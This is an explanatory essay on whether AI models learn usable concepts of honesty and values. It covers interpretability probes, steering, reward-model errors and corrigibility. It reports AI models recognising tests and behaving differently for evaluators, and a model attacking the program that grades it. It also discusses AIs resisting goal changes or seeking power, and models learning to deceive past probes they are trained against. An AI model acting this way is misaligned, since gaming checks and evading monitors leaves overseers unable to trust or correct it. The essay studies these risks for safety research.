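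Christiano also said that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his view that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants. A model that can do this has learned a lot about the people and programs that grade it. It can act on a concept of honesty when graders check for honesty, and on something else when they don't.

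A model can recognise a test without having bad motives, just as conscientious students know when they are sitting an exam. Cases where a high score and good conduct conflict give better evidence of its motives. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, attacked the program that was grading its code. In that case, at least, the grading seems to have influenced the model more than its concept of fair play did.

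Developers can respond by making the grading more accurate. In the earlier calculation, reducing the raters' predictable errors from 5% of comparisons to 0.5% would raise the number of comparisons needed to learn their habits from about 1,260 to 12,600. But developers could still exceed that number if they also use much more feedback. In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano similarly expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks (ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly) to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

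Reward hacking may also do damage beyond the tasks where it occurs. Li and colleagues list it among the kinds of training that have produced emergent misalignment, and Askin and colleagues cite research in which removing episodes of cheating from the training data did not remove the misalignment that followed. If a model already associates cheating with other bad behaviour, a grader that mistakenly rewards cheating may strengthen that other behaviour too.

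## Finding the concept inside the network and aiming at it directly

Training on feedback conveys a concept through ratings, and a model may learn what the raters favor instead. If a network already has a concept of honesty, developers might be able to bypass the ratings by locating that concept in the network's activations and connecting it directly to the system's choices. The tools for this come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks.

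### Probes and steering vectors

The simplest method starts with a set of honest texts and a set of dishonest ones. Researchers run the texts through the network, record the activations at one layer, and average them within each set. In a layer of two neurons, two honest texts might give (4, 3) and (2, 5), which average to (3, 4), and two dishonest texts might give (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which average to (0, 0). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4). This vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

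A linear probe uses such a direction to classify new texts. The point halfway between the two averages, (1.5, 2), scores 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.5, so the probe can classify any text that scores above 2.5 as honest. A text with activations (2, 1) scores 2.0, so the probe does not classify it as honest. Researchers often use an algorithm to find the direction that best fits the labels, which may differ from the one that averaging gives.

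A steering vector uses the same difference to change what the model does. If the activations are (1, 0.5) while the model composes an answer, they score 1.0. Adding half the difference, (1.5, 2), changes them to (2.5, 2.5), which scores 3.5. The later layers then compute their outputs from the changed activations. The weights stay the same, so the effect lasts only while developers keep adding the vector.

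A probe can read a concept from a direction in the network's activations even when changing the activations along that direction doesn't steer the model. Steering depends on whether later layers use the direction, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model.

Steering also has side effects. Murphy and Brostow give an approximate formula for them:

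change in the score of word t ≈ strength × (v_t · v_s)

Here v_t is the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce word t, and v_s is the direction for the intended concept, scaled to length 1. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If the direction for "honest" is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "blunt" is (1, 0), their product is 0.6, so pushing the model towards "honest" raises "blunt" 60% as much as it raises "honest".

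The formula holds only for small pushes, and larger ones can behave very differently. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also built two vectors that each steer the model well towards their own task, but whose sum steers it towards an unrelated third task.

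An algorithm searched for vectors with these properties, so the results show what can happen but are little evidence of how often it does. Hewitt argues that vectors found by training usually steer better than differences between averages, and sees no reason to consider the averages more natural, though some researchers might call the vectors found by this search unnatural. Developers who have tested an honesty vector at one strength can't assume that doubling it will double the honesty, or that adding a vector for "honest" to one for "kind" will make a model both. This is a problem for anyone hoping to assemble human values from their parts.

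### Retargeting the search

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes a more ambitious use of these tools. It assumes that a capable AI contains a general search process, which takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. Developers would find the AI's concept of whatever they want it to pursue, find the search process, and make that concept the search's goal. Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

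Alignment researchers often distinguish outer alignment, which is choosing a good goal, from inner alignment, which is getting the system to pursue it. Retargeting would solve inner alignment completely, because developers would write the goal in directly. They would still have to choose a good goal, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He expects that developers will have to build the target from the AI's concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values". Developers would probably have to repeat the procedure throughout training so that a badly aimed system doesn't have time to form.

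The proposal relies heavily on natural abstractions. If the AI's concepts are unlike human ones, developers won't be able to recognise the target or compose it from those concepts. Convergence between networks matters less, since developers could in principle study each system separately, though they would have to repeat the work for every new model.

The existence of a general search process is at least as doubtful. One commenter on the post argued that a model can't examine every possible plan. It might consider ten plans and choose the best, and most of the work would then be coming up with the ten. If someone changed how the model chooses, it would only pick the least bad of ten plans designed for something else. Another commenter cited Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised knowledge of which positions win. If someone told it to get as many pawns as possible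 instead, much of that knowledge would be useless.

Wentworth replied that a general search process can generate its own shortcuts. In a maze, for instance, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a helpful guide wherever the exit is. As an example of people doing something similar, Wentworth described a colleague whose tasks had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates. The first commenter accepted that an AI could be built with one outermost search that sets smaller problems for itself, and that retargeting this search might then work, but still expected trained systems to depend mostly on specialised skills.

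Even a successful retargeting might leave an AI worse at pursuing its new goal than it was at pursuing its old one. Developers who retarget their systems could then lose out to competitors who don't. One participant thought this was tolerable, because good interpretability tools would probably let developers retarget all the relevant systems. That seems optimistic, since it requires every leading developer to accept the loss of performance.

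### Attaching value to a concept

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that learns as a brain does, has suggested a related plan for such systems. Developers would build in a general search process, so the plan wouldn't rely on training to produce one. The plan assumes a system with two parts, a model of the world and a part that assigns a value to each thought. Developers would let the system learn from human language and video until it had a concept of human flourishing, then find the activity that corresponds to this concept and set its value very high.

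Byrnes compares the result to a person whose hero suddenly declares that the moon is wonderful. The person might collect moon-themed cards, volunteer for a lunar mission and strongly oppose a villain who wants to blow it up. Nobody has to specify these choices, because the value of a plan depends on the values of the concepts in it. If half of a plan is "human flourishing", which has a value of 10, and the other half is neutral, the plan's average value is 5, so the system will prefer it to an entirely neutral plan.

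This plan needs less convergence than Wentworth's. A system that hears people talk about human flourishing needs some concept that predicts how they use the phrase, even if it would never have formed that concept on its own. But the activity that developers find might represent "a person in a video is saying these words" rather than flourishing itself. To check, Byrnes would look at when else the activity occurs and what it connects to. Developers would also have to make the change after the system has learned the concept and before it can resist them.

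The other values also cause problems. If developers set them all to zero, the system may neglect to charge its batteries unless it works out each time how charging helps people flourish. If they let useful habits acquire value of their own, the system may eventually prefer those habits to human flourishing. Byrnes offers the plan as the least bad one he knows and doesn't claim to know whether it would lead to a good future.

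Language models have no separate part that assigns values to thoughts. The nearest equivalent is a steering vector, but it pushes the output towards a concept rather than making the model choose plans that would bring it about, so a model steered towards human flourishing might just talk about it a lot.

### How readable the concepts are

Both plans require developers to find concepts inside a network, and in 2026 this began to look easier. Most researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. A famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to try to separate these concepts.

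In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

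The new figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These extensions make sense once someone has traced them. But a neuron for honesty might also respond to related things, such as bluntness or a confessional tone, and a system aimed at the neuron would be aimed at those too.

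The essay drew sharp criticism. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure could be right even if researchers knew the main function of most neurons, because a list of parts doesn't explain how they work together.

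More systematic studies support part of Cammarata's case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons do as well as sparse autoencoders at describing a computation with few units. Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), concludes that people can describe neurons briefly and predict when the neurons will fire.

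*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model activates for two unrelated subjects, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases.

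Even if the individual neurons in a network are readable, the network as a whole may not be. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, because it has so many more in total.

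Neurons are already useful in practice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do. The selected neurons also detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now focuses on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and on finding the causes of bad behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Both tasks are uses for a probe, and rewriting a model's goals would require much more precision.

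### Moving a concept to another model

If networks represent things in similar ways, developers who find a concept in one model may be able to carry it over to the next. Jha and colleagues tested an extreme version of this with text-embedding models, which turn passages into lists of numbers. They trained a translator on one model's numbers for some passages and another model's numbers for different passages, so it had no matched pairs to learn from. They trained it to produce numbers that resembled the second model's output, to recover roughly the original numbers when it translated them back, and to preserve how similar passages were to one another.

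To test the translator, the researchers checked whether the translation of a passage was closer to the right passage than to any of 8,191 others. It was in 82–100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. The translator had been trained on passages from questions and answers based on Wikipedia. On medical records, the rate ranged from 1% to 100%, and the perfect scores came from two models built on the same underlying network. For one pair, training on a million passages from each model gave 92%, but cutting one model's share to 10,000 gave 1%. The models evidently share a structure, but a translator that works on everyday topics may fail on a specialised one.

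Murphy and Brostow moved steering vectors between language models. They found the rotation that best matched the directions for 6,000 words in two models, then used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words. The side effects of a transferred vector resembled those of the receiving model's own vector, with a correlation of 0.78 in the middle layers. That is 92% of the 0.85 they got with the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space.

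Transfers to systems that handle images worked surprisingly well. Adding the rotated difference between "elephant" and "dog" to one half of a picture of two dogs can make a vision-language model report an elephant in that half only. But success varies a lot between kinds of transfer. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved language-switching vectors from a larger Gemma 2 model to a smaller one, where they had almost no effect for some languages.

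| Transfer | Success with the transferred vector | Success with the receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|
| Object names, from language models to half an image in Qwen3-VL | 92% | 100% |
| Object names, from language models to the image generator SDXL | 55% | 89% |
| Czech, from Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 2B | 2% | 42% |
| Bulgarian, from Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 2B | 1% | 31% |

Transfer worked better for languages that were more common in a sample of web text. Qwen3-VL and SDXL had also learned from images paired with text, which may have helped. When Murphy and Brostow tried image classifiers trained without text, the transferred vectors had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiver's own vectors, and about two thirds of that effect also applied to related categories. For instance, a vector for one breed of dog would mostly favour dogs in general.

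Nearly all of this evidence is about concrete nouns and languages, where it is easy to check whether the transfer worked. The closest result for a concept like honesty is discouraging. When Murphy and Brostow steered different models towards the same word, each with its own vector, the side effects had a correlation of only about 0.45. Two models could therefore both have a usable direction for "honest" and still differ considerably in what else changes when developers steer with it.

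### What the model knows and what people would believe

A probe learns from labels people provide, so it may learn to predict what people would believe instead of what the model represents as true. The problem of extracting a model's own knowledge when nobody can check the answer is called eliciting latent knowledge.

For example, a model that reviews company accounts might have one neuron that is positive when the model's own evidence indicates that a statement is true, and another that is positive when an auditor would believe the statement. The auditor is right in every training example, so true statements give (1, 1) and false ones give (−1, −1). A probe based on the difference between these averages, (2, 2), gives both neurons equal weight. A false statement that hides a fraud the auditor would miss gives (−1, 1), and the probe scores it 0, on the borderline between true and false. A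 probe that used only the second neuron would have done just as well in training but would classify this statement as true.

Developers can address this by including cases where the auditor is wrong, such as frauds they hid themselves and true statements that look suspicious. True statements then give (1, 1) and (1, −1), which average to (1, 0), and false ones give (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), which average to (−1, 0). The difference is (2, 0), so the probe no longer depends on the auditor's judgment.

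This helps, but developers can label only cases where they know the answer, so the probe might have learned what a person with their information would believe. Such a probe would be better than one that had learned the auditor's opinion, but it would still miss a fraud that no person could uncover, which is the case where a probe would be most valuable.

Optimists can add that truth is a more natural concept than any particular person's beliefs, and that a model needs it for many more tasks. This makes it likely that the model represents what is true, but a probe may still fail to find that representation, because language models also have plenty of practice at predicting what people believe.

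Looking inside a model can at least reveal knowledge that doesn't show up in its answers. Some developers use "unlearning" to make models forget hazardous information, but Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the information instead of removing it. Examining neurons helped show how the methods hide it. However, the researchers already knew which facts to look for, so they could tell when they had found them.

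A concept of honesty poses an extra difficulty because the texts used to find it are usually about someone other than the model. The resulting direction may mean "this character is honest", which a deceptive model could represent while lying. Byrnes raises the same problem for a concept such as "I am being helpful". To find it, developers would need to observe the model when it is being sincerely helpful, but they can't tell from its behaviour whether it is sincere.

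### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers also use models to check one another. The convergence that lets concepts transfer between models weakens this safeguard, because models that represent things in similar ways are likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of two models misjudges 10% of statements. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of statements. If each model is wrong with probability p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both will be wrong with probability

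p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%. The second model then misses more than half of the first one's errors, instead of a tenth.

The rate at which two models agree is a poor measure of this risk, because accurate models often agree even when their errors are independent. Two models that each judge 90% of statements correctly as true or false, with independent errors, will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, their agreement is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = half of the way from that 82% baseline to perfect agreement. Developers choosing a checker should compare this corrected figure as well as accuracy, since a slightly less accurate model that makes different errors may catch more mistakes.

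The harm depends on why the first model is wrong. If it is mistaken, a similar model will probably be mistaken too. If it is lying, it has the correct information, and a checker with the same information is well placed to notice. Similar representations would also make the first model's activations easier for the checker to interpret. So convergence may help a checker catch deliberate deception, provided that the checker has no motive to go along with the lie.

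Detecting a misconception that the models share requires evidence from outside them, such as running the code, counting the stock in the warehouse or asking the customer what she understood. This works for facts. But if every model counts a carefully worded half-truth as honest, the only outside evidence is people's judgement, and people may not notice the half-truth either.

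## Whether the concept survives strong optimisation

Even if a model's behaviour depends on a concept of honesty close to the human one, a strong enough search may find statements that score as more honest than they are. The risk is greatest when the system searches for the statement with the highest honesty score instead of only judging the statements it receives.

### Picking the highest score

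A simple model shows how much this matters. Each option has a true value V, but the system sees only a score, which is the true value plus an error X:

score = V + X

Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores, V + X, then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41. The largest of a million draws from a normal distribution is on average about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score is about 4.86 × 1.41 ≈ 6.9. True value and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of that. The chosen option therefore scores about 6.9 but is worth only about 3.4, while the best of the million options is worth about 4.9.

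A noisier score does worse. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, true value makes up only 1/(1 + 2²), or a fifth, of the winning score, or about 2.2 out of 10.9. But either result is much better than a random choice, which is worth 0 on average, and more searching always helps. If errors really behaved like this, an imperfect concept of human values would waste some of what a powerful system could achieve but wouldn't lead to disaster.

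### Rare but enormous errors

That reassuring result depends on very large errors being almost impossible. The chance that a standard normal error exceeds 10 is about 1 in 10^23. Some quantities, such as financial returns, have heavy tails, which means that extreme values are rare but nowhere near that rare. Formally, X is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

In other words, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

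One example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, for which the chance of exceeding a large x is about 1.1/x³. An error above 10 then occurs about once in a thousand options, and an error above 100 about once in a million. Typical errors hardly change. Half of them are smaller than about 0.8, compared with 0.7 for the normal distribution. The results of a long search, however, change completely:

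| Options searched | Best true value among them | True value of the top scorer, normal error | True value of the top scorer, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.035 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 0.0035 |

The heavy-tailed score works nearly as well as the other score when there are ten options, but is hardly better than picking at random when there are a million. A score of 100 could come from a true value near 100, which is practically impossible, or from an error near 100, which a million options may well include. The option with the highest score therefore has a huge error and a true value close to the average.

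Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens in general. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. (Garriga-Alonso later argued that alignment will happen by default.) If the error is independent of true value and has much heavier tails, then as the threshold t rises,

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V]

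so the options that pass an extremely high threshold are on average no better than the rest. If the error is independent and its tails are light enough, and true value has no upper limit, then the average true value of the options that pass rises without limit.

Developers can't easily tell from tests on ordinary cases which of these situations they are in. In the heavy-tailed example, a test on 1,000 random options has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including an error above 100.

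Light tails aren't enough either if the size of the error depends on the kind of option. Kwa and colleagues describe a score that is exactly right for every option worth more than 1 or less than −1. For the mediocre options in between, it adds a normal error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. An option worth more than 10 turns up about once in 10^23 draws, but a mediocre option that scores more than 10 turns up about once in two million. A hard enough search will therefore almost always end with an option worth no more than 1. A concept of honesty could fail this way if it were reliable on plain statements but erratic on long contracts.

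### Reward models under pressure

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is

Σ P × log(P / Q)

where Q is the original probability of each output, P is the new one, and the sum runs over all outputs. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors can defeat this penalty. In the example above, suppose a model learns to produce an output with an error of more than a million once in every 100,000 answers. Its average score rises by at least 10, but its divergence from the original model is only about 0.0003. True value hardly changes. The theorem shows that such solutions exist, not that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues think that training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence.

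They also tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts were roughly normally distributed, though its scores for random strings were harder to interpret. An algorithm that searched for text the larger model would overrate found none that scored more than about 1.9 points above the chatbot's average.

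But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found in 2023 that optimising hard against small reward models eventually lowers true performance. Light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause this. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, so what a reward model overrates most also tends to be bad in other ways. For example, if a reward model overrates confident answers, training against it will remove honest admissions of doubt, and true value will fall as the score rises.

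These reward models are small and old, and a better one should stay accurate for longer. But the systems trained against reward models have also become much better at finding errors in them, and Mythos attacked its grader directly.

### Images that maximise a concept

People can see which images score highest on a concept that an image network has learned. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to fool a network, often so slightly that a person barely notices. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith gives the example of a picture of a gorilla that a classifier labels a school bus.

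Tiny changes can do this because their effects add up. A small colour image consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Suppose the score for "school bus" is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by 0.01 or −0.01. If every number changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15. Random changes of the same size would typically alter it by only about 0.04. A network can therefore be very reliable on noisy photographs and still fail when someone searches for a change that fools it.

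Fort and Whitaker (2025) reported in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* that large models still had this weakness and that no defence had worked at scale. They cited attacks on GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. They also experimented with CLIP, which represents images and captions in the same space, by adjusting an image to make CLIP's representation of it match a caption's as closely as possible. When they adjusted the pixels directly, the match was nearly perfect, but the image looked like noise.

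They then changed the search so that it built each image as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up to full resolution, and adjusted all the layers at once. They also shifted the image at random and added noise at each step, so only patterns that survived these disturbances could score well. The same networks now produced recognisable pictures of a volcanic eruption in Iceland and of Cambridge on a winter night.

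Fort and Whitaker's result makes the case for optimism stronger than adversarial examples alone would suggest. CLIP was trained only to match images with captions, yet its concepts contained enough detail to generate images. But for any caption, both natural images and noise-like ones score highly, and which kind the search finds depends on how the researchers restrict it. Fort and Whitaker could design a good restriction because people know a lot about what photographs look like. Nobody has a comparable description of good plans, especially plans that no person would have thought of.

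Even with the restriction, the search tended to write the caption's words into the picture, since an image containing the words "volcanic eruption" matches that caption well. The researchers had to penalise anything resembling text. Some versions of CLIP also produced much worse pictures than others for no obvious reason. Combining three versions helped only slightly, as one would expect if similar networks make similar mistakes.

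### The faces argument

Yudkowsky has long argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a goal that leaves out one important part of it could lead to a future with almost no value. In his best-known example, an AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom fills the future with one perfect experience, repeated forever.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks this is the wrong kind of mistake to worry about. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she points out that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet networks that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. A network that learns from many examples makes smaller errors. Among the artificial faces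 Grace had seen on a popular website, the only blatant failure was a face made of neon green goo. She suggests that if AI learns values as well as it learned faces, it may carry them out better than she does.

Soares replied that he would be impressed when the image a network rates as most face-like looks human. A generator produces typical faces, but a system that acts on a concept of good may look for whatever scores highest on it. Someone who wants a brilliant essay doesn't want the one a language model rates as most probable, which might be a single word repeated over and over.

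Others thought Soares was testing the wrong thing. Face generators don't work by maximising a face score, which may be why they work so well. The most probable face from a typical generator looks normal. A powerful AI might likewise produce plans resembling those that good people make, without searching for the plan that scores highest. One participant suspected that an image designed to excite a person's face-detecting brain cells as much as possible would look monstrous, even though people recognise faces well.

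Each side is right about a different kind of system. Grace gives a good reason to expect networks to learn concepts without leaving out a major part. But the faces are evidence only about typical samples, and a direct search for the maximum can find noise-like images that CLIP scores as matching a caption. As the table above shows, even a heavy-tailed score is useful for choosing among ten options. An AI that drafts ten sensible plans and picks the one it considers most honest is much safer than one that searches billions of strange plans. However, developers have strong reasons to build systems that search widely, because some of the best solutions are ones that nobody would think of.

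### How wrong is too wrong

Grace also questions whether a powerful AI's values need to match human values exactly. People would probably still disagree about values after long reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went, so human values cover a range. Letting an AI with values in that range decide the future would be no worse, on average, than letting some other person decide it. Grace also says she can't describe a goal close enough to human values for training to produce it but wrong enough to be catastrophic.

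Carlsmith raises a similar problem for believers in fragile value. The usual theoretical argument is that two goals can agree on familiar options but disagree across a much larger set, so that the best option according to one is only average according to the other. The argument is not specific to AI, so it seems to imply that even slight differences between two people's values would lead to disaster if either person could optimise the whole future. Carlsmith accepts that AIs may differ from people much more than people differ from one another, but thinks anyone who believes the argument should also worry about powerful humans.

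In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that strange behaviour in current AIs is a problem even if it occurs only in extreme cases. Practically every choice is extreme for a superintelligence, they say, because it has options that nobody has had before. They compare this to modern food, nearly all of which is extreme by our ancestors' standards. They add that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme, and quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on how optimisers often push any variable their goal ignores to an extreme value.

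For example, suppose an AI has 100 hours to divide between writing software and checking it, and people consider both equally important. If the AI's goal gives 3 points for each hour of writing and 2.9 for each hour of checking, an error of about 3% in the weights, the highest-scoring plan spends all 100 hours on writing and none on checking.

This result depends on each extra hour on a task adding the same number of points. If the points instead grow with the square root of the hours, each extra hour adds less than the one before. The best plan is then about 52 hours of writing and 48 of checking, and the error hardly matters. People do seem to value most things with diminishing returns, which supports Grace's view that small errors in weights may be harmless. But if the goal gives no points for checking, the AI will spend no time on it, whether or not returns diminish.

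Yudkowsky no longer relies much on examples like boredom. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current methods are too crude to produce such a near miss. He expects an AI to get parts of the goal roughly right on its training data, but he expects whatever maximises those parts outside the data to be far from what its makers hoped for. This version of the argument is harder to answer with generated faces, because Yudkowsky already assumes that the AI handles typical cases well.

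### Goals and filters

Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign" for an AI that people would trust to optimise the entire future. Its values would have to be almost exactly right. Carlsmith thinks that even a perfect sovereign would take over the world, since it could then do more good. He therefore wants developers to aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power.

He compares an AI motivated by honesty with one motivated by "schmonesty", an alien concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. If the first AI is safe because it refuses to lie to gain power, the second may be equally safe, provided schmonesty also rules out those lies. Similarly, two people can disagree about whether a strange hypothetical counts as dishonest and still both be trustworthy at work.

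Carlsmith treats honesty as a filter. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available. She won't lie now even to avoid telling five lies later, so she isn't trying to minimise the total number of lies. Carlsmith compares this filtering to recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph, which takes a less exact concept than creating the most cat-like image possible. Even if an AI did look for the action that best fit "schmonesty", its slightly different concept of honesty, the result might be odd without involving a takeover. An AI with a long-term goal, by contrast, has a reason to seek power almost whatever the goal is.

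A filter can still let dishonest plans through if the AI searches hard for something else, such as profit. Suppose 10% of an AI's possible plans are dishonest, and its filter wrongly accepts one in a hundred of those. If the AI considers ten plans, there is about a 1% chance that a dishonest one gets through. If it considers a million, about 1,000 get through, along with about 900,000 honest ones. Suppose it then picks the most profitable plan, and dishonesty adds three standard deviations to a plan's profit. The best dishonest plan will be about 6.2 standard deviations above the honest average and the best honest one about 4.8, so the AI will usually choose a dishonest plan even though it selects only for profit.

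Carlsmith recognises this problem, which alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. If developers block some routes to a goal, a capable system may find a similar route that they didn't block. He also mentions that an AI might start describing the world in new terms, as people did when they adopted quantum mechanics, so that its old concept of lying no longer applies properly. When a questioner at his talk asked whether search makes learned concepts less reliable, he agreed that intense search is a reason to worry about how those concepts generalise.

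He has several partial answers. Developers can limit what the AI is able to do, so that few dangerous plans are open to it. They can also make the AI averse to failed attempts, so that a small desire for power doesn't outweigh the risk of failure. And they may be able to instruct it to avoid resisting human control in general, instead of giving it a list of forbidden acts. He is most optimistic about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with research on aligning stronger ones.

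### Whether obedience is fragile too

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that accepts correction would be a better target than a sovereign, but they expect attempts to build a correctable AI to fail. In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, also from the supplement, they argue that training for corrigibility will produce brittle proxies that look right in tests but fail as the AI becomes more capable. A model trained on human text might also just be playing an obedient character.

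More fundamentally, Yudkowsky and Soares think that training an AI to be both very capable and very corrigible will probably damage one quality or the other. They argue that solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and that an AI's safeguards are obstacles to whatever it is trying to achieve. An AI also has a reason to resist changes to its goals, much as a person would refuse a pill that made them enjoy murder.

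The calculation about dishonest plans supports part of this, since the search for profit undermined the filter without being designed to. But it doesn't show that every filter will fail. If the filter wrongly accepted one dishonest plan in a billion, a search through a million plans would almost certainly not find one that passed. Carlsmith points out that nobody has given an argument for the "fragility of corrigibility" like the one for the fragility of value. Anyone making that argument would have to show that a slight change in an obedient AI's motives leads to a catastrophic grab for power, not merely to odd behaviour, and explain why current models generalise as well as they do.

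How far a model's good behaviour has to generalise depends partly on whether developers increase its intelligence and its freedom at the same time. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly imagine an AI that becomes much more intelligent just as it gains dangerous options. Carlsmith proposes that developers raise its intelligence while it has no such options, test it thoroughly at that level, and only then give it more freedom. In his talk he compares this to getting to know an emulated human brain before giving it an important job, and not giving it an intelligence-enhancing drug on its first day. He admits that this approach would be much harder if AI were advancing very fast or developers switched to a new kind of system. An AI that hides its motives would also defeat the tests.

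Another questioner suggested that corrigibility might be lost over time, because a corrigible AI accepts changes to its values that make it less corrigible, while an incorrigible one resists being changed back. If each generation had a 1% chance of losing corrigibility for good, the chance of it lasting 100 generations would be about 37%. Carlsmith answered that people could use corrigible AIs to help keep the next generation corrigible, so the risk need not stay constant.

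Max Harms, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, goes further than Carlsmith. In an interview, he argues that an AI should defer entirely to its operators and have no values of its own, because even values that people share would become distorted as the system improved itself. On this view, a good concept of honesty would help an AI understand instructions, but giving it honesty as a goal would be dangerous.

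### Which hopes need an exact match

The hope that an AI could work out what is good and then shape the long-term future accordingly requires the closest match, because the AI would choose among options far outside anything people have judged, and nobody could correct it afterwards. Grace may be right that there is some room for error, but no one knows how much, and the heavy-tailed example shows that we can learn little about this from good performance on ordinary cases.

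A reward model used in training has to be accurate only on the outputs that training reaches, and developers can collect new human judgements as those outputs change. This works as long as people can still recognise a bad output.

If an AI follows instructions and can recognise the few kinds of action that would be catastrophic, having quite odd concepts of honesty and many other things would reduce its usefulness more than its safety. It must recognise those catastrophic actions very reliably, and the more plans it considers, the more reliable it must be.

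Monitoring requires a less precise concept than other uses do. A probe that separates blatant deception from ordinary conduct is helpful even if it misjudges white lies and tactful omissions. But if developers train a model against the probe's score until the alarms stop, the model may learn to deceive in ways the probe doesn't detect. To prevent this, the probe would need to be nearly as exact as a concept used as a goal.
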